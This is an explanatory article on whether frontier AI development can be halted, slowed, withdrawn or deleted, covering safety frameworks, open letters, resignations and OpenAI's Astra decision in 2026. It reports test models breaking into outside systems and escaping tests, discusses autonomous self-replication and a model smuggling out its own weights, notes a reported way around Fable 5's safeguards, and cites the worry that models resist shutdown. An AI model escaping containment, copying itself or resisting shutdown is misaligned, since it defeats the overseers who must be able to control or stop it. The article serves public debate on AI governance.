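# Halting or Deleting Frontier AI Models: What It Would Take and Why It Is Called Impractical

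## What can be stopped, withdrawn or destroyed

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A handful of companies build nearly all of them. Some researchers, politicians and campaigners want those companies to stop developing stronger models. Others want them to withdraw existing models from public use, destroy them and never rebuild them. Such calls go back at least to an open letter of 2023. In 2026, after models being tested broke into outside computer systems, some of the companies began to slow down or pause. The usual reply is that stopping is impractical while companies and countries race towards superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work.

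How practical it is to stop a frontier model depends a good deal on which form of it is to be stopped. A model starts as a training run, becomes a file, and then runs as a service that many people use. It is often also used to build other models. A company or a government can act on any of these without acting on the rest.

The word "frontier" has two meanings. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models by danger, as highly capable models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have abilities posing severe risks to public safety. The chipmaker NVIDIA's risk framework defines them by rank, as general-purpose models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced models now in existence. Under a ranking, a model drops out of the class once better ones appear, even though it is no safer than before. A ranking therefore suits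 a rule about the next model, but a demand to destroy an old one has to rest on danger.

### One model from training run to retirement

Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is a useful example because Anthropic described at length how it built the model, and because much happened to the model within a few months.

The first and longest phase of the model's training was pretraining, in which it predicted the next word or part of a word throughout an enormous body of text, and each error led to a small adjustment of its internal numbers. This took a large number of chips, and the computing work involved, counted in arithmetic operations, is called compute. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the text came from the public web, from public and private datasets, and from other AI models that had generated it for the purpose. Further training,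 called post-training, then turned the raw predictor into an assistant whose conduct fits a written set of values.

During training, Anthropic saved "snapshots", or copies of the model at various points. A company that destroyed the finished model but kept a late snapshot could resume training from there for a fraction of the cost of starting over.

Training produces a model's weights, a file of numbers. To run the model, a person needs only this file and enough chips. Anthropic made two products from one set of weights. Fable 5, for general use, came with classifiers, which are programs that screen requests for topics such as cybersecurity and biology and pass those requests to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 has the same weights with the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners. Taking Fable 5 off the market would therefore not by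 itself affect Mythos 5.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists where the model was available on its first day, including Anthropic's own interface for other firms' software and the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, gave its customers two separate ways to use the model, one of which keeps their data inside Amazon's systems. A cloud company that serves a model from its own data centres needs working copies of the weights there, so by the end of release day the weights were very probably stored in several places, by more than one company.

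InfoQ reported that a US government export directive forced Fable 5 offline within three days. The directive suspended access but did not destroy the weights. By September, AWS was selling a successor, Fable 5.1, under extra rules on data retention, safety review and access (AWS, 2026).

Other people can also make new models out of an existing one. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, and anyone with access to its answers can train a second model on them, a method known as distillation. One of Fable 5's classifiers is meant to detect distillation attempts. Anthropic kept the weights of Fable 5 to itself and its partners, but makers of open-weight models let anyone download theirs, so they can't control what others build from the day of release. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) says that a developer that releases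 its weights, or suffers a leak, "will in effect be unable to decommission" the systems that others build from them.

Anthropic retires old models because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number on offer, but it does not destroy them. The company's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could make them available again. Destroying a released Claude model would break that promise.

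### Five demands

People who want frontier AI stopped ask for five different things, and each takes hold of a different part of this life.

| Demand | What it acts on | What it leaves in place | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Access to a released model | The weights, and any models derived from them | Yes, by restoring access |
| Slowdown | The rate at which stronger models appear | Existing models; training at a reduced pace | Yes, by speeding up again |
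| Halt | Training runs for stronger models | Existing models, usually still in use | Yes, by resuming the runs |
| Deletion | Every copy of the weights, snapshots included | Training data, code, know-how, derived models | No, except by building the model again |
| Ban on rebuilding | New training, distillation or theft that would yield the same ability | Any copies that already exist | Yes, by lifting the ban |

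News reports conflate different ways of restricting AI models. At the end of November 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. That measure delays access to unreleased models and does not cover training. A day later, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January and would wait 14 days before using any new model to improve future ones. Those two steps slow development but do not affect models already on sale.

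In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; it means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. OpenAI went further that year by pausing its frontier training and moving resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. This is a halt by one company, although the headline describes it as a slowdown. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a pause in September that covered both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models.

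Halting the whole field is a much larger undertaking. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes it as a coordinated and collectively enforced moratorium on dangerous AI, possibly lasting decades, until the technical problems of safety have robust solutions. It distinguishes this from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let governments impose a halt if they chose to. A government could want the switch without currently intending to use it.

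A halt can cover different stages of a model's life cycle. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, distinguishes the power to restrict training, post-training and inference, which is the running of a finished model. A halt in the ordinary sense restricts only training, so it would not have affected Fable 5, which was already trained. The researchers point out that limits on training come too late for a dangerous model that already exists, and that authorities would have to control who runs it and on what hardware.

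Deletion is the demand with the least practice behind it, though at least one developer's own safety framework allows for it. A safety framework is a published set of rules on which risks would make a company hold back or stop a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve by 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that allows, as a last resort, "full market removal or deletion of the model and its components". The mention of components matters because deleting Fable 5 would mean finding the final file, the snapshots, the partners' copies and the backups, and would also delete Mythos 5.

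If Anthropic deleted a model's file, it would still have the data, the code and the people to train much the same model again for the price of the compute. Without a ban on rebuilding, deletion would only delay the model's return by the time retraining takes. This is why the fourth demand, for deletion, usually comes with the fifth, for a ban on rebuilding.

Reversible measures are easier to agree to, but they last only as long as people are willing to maintain them. Developers also often take an irreversible step in the opposite direction by publishing a model's weights, which cannot then be recalled.

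### Two meanings of "replication"

Writers on this subject use "replication" for two very different events. In the first, people produce a model of the same ability again by training a new one, distilling an existing one or stealing the weights. "Rebuilding" is a clearer word for this. People decide to do it and pay for it, so the means of preventing it are the usual ones for human conduct, such as law, export controls and security.

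In the other case, a model copies its own weights onto other machines and runs there without anybody's permission. Barnett and colleagues give "autonomous replication" as an example of a measurable ability that should trigger a set response, such as halting development or tightening security. Self-copying would mainly affect deletion, because a company cannot destroy copies it does not know about. A ban on rebuilding the model would not prevent it from copying itself.

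### Who is racing, and towards what

Few American companies are in the race. In September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safeguards with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The first five compete to build the strongest models, and Nvidia sells the chips they need. The accord commits the companies to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. IANS does not mention a commitment to slow down.

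Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind the frontier. Many of their best models are open-weight, so the developers can hardly withdraw them after release.

The US and Chinese governments stand behind the companies. Each hopes to gain a geopolitical advantage from the technology, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is titled "Winning the Race", and Trump said at the signing of the accord that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. Days later, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the White House had also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

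In the argument about halting, the "superintelligence" they are racing towards means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. In official American papers the term now covers all AI, because on the day of the accord Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "Artificial Intelligence".

The idea that such a race can be won rests largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. A lead of a few months in ordinary technology may stay at a few months, but a lead in AI that builds better AI might keep growing. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this had begun to happen across the industry and had been the main cause of much faster progress since roughly the summer. People who fear a rival more than the AI itself treat recursive self-improvement as a reason to hurry,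 while those who fear the AI more treat it as a reason to stop. Not everyone in the race accepts that there will be a single winner. OpenAI says it wants an industry in which many companies can succeed.

### The charge of impracticality

The word "impractical" covers at least seven claims. The first is that a company that stops alone loses; OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The second is that rivals will not join. Homeland Security Newswire observes that commercial competitors rarely hold back in a gold rush. The third is that copies survive on partners' servers or on the computers of everyone who downloaded an open-weight model. The fourth is that somebody will build the model again. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wants stronger protection against theft and unauthorised distillation even for a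 slowdown. The fifth is that China will continue, which is the fear behind Trump's rejection of a slowdown. The sixth is that nobody can check whether others are complying; OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers hold to comparable standards. The seventh is that too much money is at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a race for market share and investors' cash in which Anthropic calls for restraint while preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Quartz reported that Amodei had called the trillions at stake a "trap" in an earlier essay.

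The claim that stopping is infeasible often comes with a separate objection, that it is undesirable. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. The last two are reasons for not wanting to stop and have no bearing on whether anyone could. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI can be built safely, so he evidently thinks a single company can stop. He must mean that a stop binding everyone is infeasible.

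Supporters of a halt accept part of the argument that it is impractical. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that the consensus and political will are currently lacking. Barnett and colleagues find that most plans for a halt depend on some technology that does not yet exist even as a working prototype. They conclude that governments should start building it now.

The seven claims are objections to different demands. Surviving copies are an obstacle to deletion but hardly matter to a halt on new training. Competition from China is a strong argument against a long halt by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against withdrawing a single model for a few weeks. Verifying compliance is a problem only when one party's restraint depends on another's. Fable 5 went offline in June on one government's order, which did not require China's agreement.

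## The argument for stopping, and who makes it

A halt would keep companies from building new models, while deletion would destroy a model that already exists. Deletion is the more demanding proposal because a company cannot reverse it. The arguments for the two rest on different premises, so a person can accept one and reject the other.

### The case for a halt

The argument for halting development usually has these steps:

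1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed within years.
2. Nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under human control.
3. A superintelligence outside human control could do permanent harm, up to the extinction of humanity.
4. Safety research will not catch up while companies race, but it could if they stopped.
5. Companies should therefore stop until it has caught up.

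Benton (2026) forecasts in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that people may be living alongside AI agents smarter than any human within a couple of years. If he is wrong about the date, the argument is not much weaker, because it depends only on the companies building such agents before anyone has learned to control them.

The companies concede much of the argument about control. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, saying that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote at the end of November that even a perfectly aligned system might escape control if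 it were vastly beyond human understanding.

Nobody can measure how likely the worst outcome is. Smith cites a 2024 survey of thousands of AI researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5 to 10 per cent. The average was between 15 and 20 per cent, so a minority must have given very high numbers. These are opinions about an event without precedent, and they deserve less weight than an engineer's estimate of how often a valve fails. But the argument for stopping can hold even if the true chance of extinction is much lower. At 1 per cent, the expected loss would still be about 80 million lives.

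Whether a halt would help safety research depends on what researchers could do with the time. Amodei objects to the 2023 pause proposals because he thinks models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought researchers could learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This view supports halting new training while researchers continue to study existing models, but it is also a reason not to delete those models.

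Someone can accept all this without calling for a halt, since a slowdown would also give safety research more time. Amodei wants a slowdown. Benton thinks even holding progress to its present pace could be a win, because the companies are aiming to go much faster. People who want a complete stop generally also believe that present methods cannot produce a safe superintelligence at any speed.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

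The first widely known call for a halt was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training any system "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules that outsiders would audit. The signatories cited human cloning and eugenics, among other things that societies had decided to stop, as precedents.

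The letter was a request for a halt in the narrow sense. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not imply a ban on using systems already on the market.

More than 31,000 people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, who signed it, launched a competing company, xAI, the same year. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind soon signed a different statement, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but their companies continued to develop AI.

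Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign the pause letter because he thought its demands were too modest. In an essay for *Time* that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and for the closure of the large chip clusters where companies train their models. He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, developed the argument in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue mainly that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and so cannot choose what goals a system ends up with. They conclude that a superintelligence whose goals differed even slightly from human ones would have no reason to keep people alive, whichever company or country built it.

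In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second call, much shorter and more sweeping than the first. The signatories asked for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first signatories, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work behind modern AI; five Nobel laureates; the retired US military chief Mike Mullen; Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice; and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. By August 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures,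 over four times as many as the 2023 letter.

The signatories disagree about what they signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal demand for a global ban, unlike the 2023 call for a temporary pause. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in the institute's announcement that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both readings fit the text, because a ban that ends when developers can show that their work is safe is also a safety requirement, but the difference would start to matter if showing this took decades.

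Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that a moratorium would be hard to carry out and that the statement did not explain how to do it. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that a public consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Within weeks, researchers published a detailed proposal for an international agreement, but no government has adopted it.

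Some legislators have also called for a halt. In February 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former minister, argued for a British-led moratorium. He writes in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that no country has an interest in losing control of its own military systems, and that states reached agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons when relations were also tense. He notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. In August US Senator Bernie Sanders told the companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", The National reported.

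### The resignations of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned. He explained on X that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives who phrase things sensibly for the press express fear in private. Hubinger, who was staying at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

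Coxon's complaint was about the race. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake.

Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before, and published his reasons on 11 September. He describes colleagues who are terrified of the systems they build but feel trapped. They expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop, but fear taking part in enormous harm if they carry on. Despite his own fears, he asks only that companies disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check their safety frameworks. He thinks restraint is technically possible but politically out of reach while the public cannot see what goes on inside the companies. He has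 since moved to METR, which does independent assessments of this kind.

Smith notes that similar people had resigned before, including Hinton from Google in 2023 and Daniel Kokotajlo from OpenAI in 2024, and he is not sure why Coxon's post reached so many more readers. The post followed a summer in which models under test had broken into outside systems and thousands of AI company employees had signed a July letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Within days, Amodei published his call for a slowdown. Ya Libnan reports that by late November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' strongest internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones entirely.

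### The case for deletion

A halt would leave every existing model where it is. The argument for going further has four steps:

1. The model can do grave harm.
2. Its safeguards can fail.
3. Nobody can recall a copy that has leaked or that someone has stolen.
4. Keeping the model therefore carries a risk that only destruction removes.

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom gives the clearest statement of the argument in *On model weight preservation*, a response to Anthropic's November 2025 promise to keep the weights of its released models. He imagines that a model has been on sale for some time when someone discovers that it is extremely good at, say, designing biological weapons or improving itself. The company must then be able to shut it down at once. If the danger is severe enough, he argues, keeping the weights even after the shutdown may be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider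 could steal them, or the model or a related one could smuggle them out. He thinks this scenario is plausible enough that Anthropic should not have made the promise.

A real model came close to fitting the description a few months later, in April 2026, when Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5. The company judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release and gave access to roughly 50 organisations so that they could repair their software. The Substack writer alimcforever argues that Anthropic should never have created Mythos, and that "the next most ethical thing, once it existed, was to destroy it". In this account, Anthropic could have destroyed or frozen the weights, or held back all use until binding international rules existed, but it chose to give large corporations privileged access.

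There is decent evidence that Mythos could do harm. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated multi-step cyberattack in three of ten attempts. The safeguards are disputed. In June the US government believed it had learned of a way to bypass those on Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and the risk no different from that of other models on the market (Hendrix, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

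A way around a model's safeguards is a reason to withdraw the model, and withdrawal is enough because a model that is switched off answers no requests. The argument for deletion depends on the security around the stored weights failing. That argument is stronger than the dispute over Fable 5 suggests, because a thief would get the model without its classifiers.

It is hard to deny that nobody can recall a stolen copy, but the claim that only destruction removes the risk is more doubtful. A reader of Haggstrom's essay proposed moving a dangerous model to a high-security facility with no network connection, where researchers could study it until it was deleted on a fixed date. It would be very hard for a model that runs only there to copy itself out, although an employee could still steal it.

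Destroying one company's model also leaves other companies' models untouched. In the institute's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two tries out of ten, one fewer than Mythos Preview. Krikorian adds that in June two Chinese developers released strong models that anyone can download, though he does not claim they matched Mythos. These models weaken alimcforever's argument that nobody else could have built such a model because the United States controls the best chips.

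Deleting a stored copy of a model prevents an expected harm of about *q* × (*H* − *H₀*) a year, where *q* is the chance that the copy is stolen in a given year, *H* is the harm a thief could do with it, and *H₀* is the harm the same thief could do with the best model already free to download. Better storage lowers *q*, and progress by open-weight developers raises *H₀*, so deletion prevents less harm as time passes. It prevents the most harm in a model's first months, when the owner also has the most to gain from keeping the copy.

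Despite that gain, there are reasons to preserve old models, and Haggstrom accepts several of them. Researchers need old models for comparison, and he does not dismiss the possibility that retiring a model wrongs it, if AI systems can have welfare. He rejects the argument that models should be preserved because those that expect to be shut down for good may behave dangerously to prevent it. He says a society that sets its policies to avoid angering an AI has already gone too far.

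Very few prominent people ask for deletion. The Future of Life Institute's two calls don't include it, and neither Hunt nor Benton asks for it. Its advocates are mostly individual writers such as Haggstrom and alimcforever, who have far less public backing than the 2025 statement. One likely reason is that most people who fear extinction fear it from future systems, which a halt would prevent without taking anything away from current users.

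### Whether the danger is hype

President Trump wrote on 14 September that the idea of AI destroying humanity is "a HOAX", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax’* (2026). He argued mostly about rivalry with China and said little about the technology. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant this as a criticism of their business sense, but it is hard to reconcile with the theory that their warnings are sales talk.

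That theory has more credible advocates. When Anthropic announced Mythos, Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had come to mean "most powerful", and whether the company simply lacked the computing power to serve the model to everyone. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, suspects other motives. In WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he says the companies fear liability for a damaging cyberattack. He has since accused Amodei of seeking rules that only large companies can afford.

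Coxon does not fit this view easily. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Outsiders did not treat the Mythos announcement as advertising either. Ball notes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting of bank leaders about it. All this is evidence that the fear is sincere, though it could still be mistaken.

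Some AI researchers think the fears are exaggerated. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In NewsX's *'Mythos Drama'* (2026), he attributes the alarm over Mythos to self-delusion and argues that smaller, cheaper models could probably do much the same. If he is right about the smaller models, deleting Mythos would have achieved little, but the ability to find and exploit software flaws would also be more widespread than Anthropic suggested.

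In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus bets that the model is less dangerous than Anthropic made out. He still thinks governments need to oversee what companies release, because outsiders cannot tell justified panic from advertising. Benton, who believes the danger is real, wants outside checks for much the same reason.

In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he could not understand why anyone who expected AI to make most of humanity irrelevant would rush to build it. One explanation is that, like Benton's trapped colleagues, they each believe somebody worse would otherwise do the work. In September Zuckerberg argued that no slowdown was necessary, because users will leave untrustworthy models and "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", as Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs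 don’t need to slow down* quotes him. Such competition should work for faults that customers notice and suffer from, but it gives a company much less reason to prevent harm to people who never bought the product, or a disaster with no smaller failures before it. Benton, who saw the competition from inside, says it pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

### Cures and growth forgone

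Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he has a personal sense of the harm delay can do. He thinks not building AI would either deprive people of these benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments.

Supporters of a prohibition reply that the benefits do not require superintelligence. In its announcement, the institute describes controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy and education, and Hunt thinks rules aimed only at the most powerful models need not sacrifice growth. The strength of this reply depends on whether narrower tools can find the cures, or find them nearly as fast, which nobody has shown. A halt would at least leave today's models in use, so it would give up only what stronger ones could add.

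About 60 million people die each year. If stronger AI would soon prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 30 million more deaths, a little under 0.4 per cent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, a one-year halt would then save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Counting people not yet born would strengthen the case for a halt, while the chance that others would carry on regardless would weaken it. Amodei's belief that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk implies a gain well above that threshold, unless he thinks the risk is already very small. His case against a halt must therefore rest mainly on his concern about authoritarian governments, or on the hope that a slowdown would reduce the risk as much while delaying the benefits less.

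### The model as a tool of defence

An AI system that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair it as well as those who attack it. Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reports that his colleagues fixed 271 bugs in a single release after Mythos Preview found them. More than 80 security leaders objected when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in June. They argued that the shutdown took tools away from defenders while attackers could find similar abilities elsewhere.

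Krikorian's own figures show a limit to this argument. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and the maintainers had patched 97 of them, about 6 per cent. Finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them, so giving defenders a stronger model would mostly have added to the backlog. Meanwhile, anyone else with a comparable model could have found the same unpatched flaws. The figures support giving defenders early, restricted access, as Anthropic did in April, more than general release.

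The objection also depends on the kind of harm. A programmer can fix a software flaw within hours of learning about it. Haggstrom's first example was biological weapons, and a model that helped someone design a pathogen would not give doctors a remedy nearly as quickly.

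## When a company stops by its own decision

A company can stop its own training runs without anyone's permission, so this is the simplest halt to arrange. Most leading developers have promised in writing to stop under certain conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed their work several times in 2026, though mostly for reasons that had little to do with those promises.

### Three pledges and a letter

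A company usually puts its promise to stop in its safety framework. The company describes a disaster that a model might make possible, such as an amateur producing a biological weapon, and sets a threshold at the level of ability the model would need. It tests whether a model has reached that threshold during development and before release. If the model has, the company may not go further until certain safeguards are in place.

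METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025. Nine included conditions for holding back a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. xAI had a condition for release only, and was the only one of the five American companies competing to build the strongest models that had not said when it would stop developing one.

Senator Sanders (2026) collected three of these pledges in a letter of 10 August 2026 to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg:

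- Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow its own safety procedures.
- Meta promised in 2025 that if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the danger, "we will stop development".
- OpenAI promised in 2025 to "halt further development" if a model's abilities became critical, until strong safeguards were in place.

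"That moment is here," Sanders told them. He pointed out that all three companies had lost control of models, that researchers had just used AI to create new viruses, and that the head of the CIA had called AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He wrote that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not.

This evidence fits some of the pledges better than others. A model that escapes a test is a fair sign that safety procedures have fallen behind, which was Anthropic's condition. Such an escape does not show that a Meta model had reached the critical threshold, much less that Meta could not mitigate the danger. Sanders's case was strongest against OpenAI, which had announced three days earlier that its next model might have reached the critical level for hacking.

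The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026) appeared on the day of Sanders's letter, when none of the companies had replied publicly. It notes that their pledges depend on internal thresholds, not on a senator's opinion. On 3 September, Sanders's office complained in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that none of the three had taken "meaningful steps" to keep its word. That was too sweeping, because OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training by then, but OpenAI released the model in question that same day.

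### How the wording changed

The Anthropic pledge that Sanders quoted was nearly three years old, and the company had loosened its policy since. In 2023 Anthropic sorted models into numbered safety levels, each with stricter protections than the last, and promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the promised definition of level 4 was missing from the current policy. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that it does define the abilities that would put a model at level 4. But it had not published the detailed tests for warning signs that it originally promised.

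Under the 2023 wording of its policy, Anthropic would wait for its safety work to catch up. The third version, from 2026, commits it to delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk or until it has lost its lead over its rivals, whichever comes first. The obligation is therefore weakest when competitors are closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

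OpenAI had already dropped a stricter rule from the document that contains its pledge. The company used to say that it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Since April 2025 it has allowed itself to release more dangerous models if it judges that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI said it removed the "low" and "medium" levels because it did not use them in its safety work in practice.

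The framework that METR quoted in December 2025 still contained Meta's sentence. It requires Meta to stop only if Meta cannot mitigate the danger, and Meta decides whether it can.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's pledge is the only one of the three to have faced a clear test. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, for example, a Critical model might find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without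 human help. The framework requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

In August 2026 the company had to apply these rules to a model called Astra. On 7 August it disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It told the White House and said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had pledged to halt development, not to slow it. By 18 August some of Astra's training and testing met OpenAI's new security requirements and was going ahead, while many other jobs remained on hold. On 1 September the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026)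 that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level. It released the model two days later, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), 27 days after the first disclosure.

OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise, which is to halt development only until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It can do that by writing a document. A separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Nothing in the framework clearly showed that development of Astra should have stopped completely.

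Critics had noticed the vagueness when the framework was revised. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that for the safeguards against misuse it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". It also says that the Critical threshold for hacking sounds extremely high, but Astra reached that threshold within seventeen months.

The company also judges its own compliance. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Top management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July, weeks before the decision about Astra, OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Outsiders can do little to check which account is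 right, although the value of the pledge depends on who assesses the risks. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but developers still set the thresholds themselves.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, eleven days after it had warned that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI was therefore drafting new rules for its most dangerous class of model when it already had, and wanted to sell, a model that probably belonged in that class.

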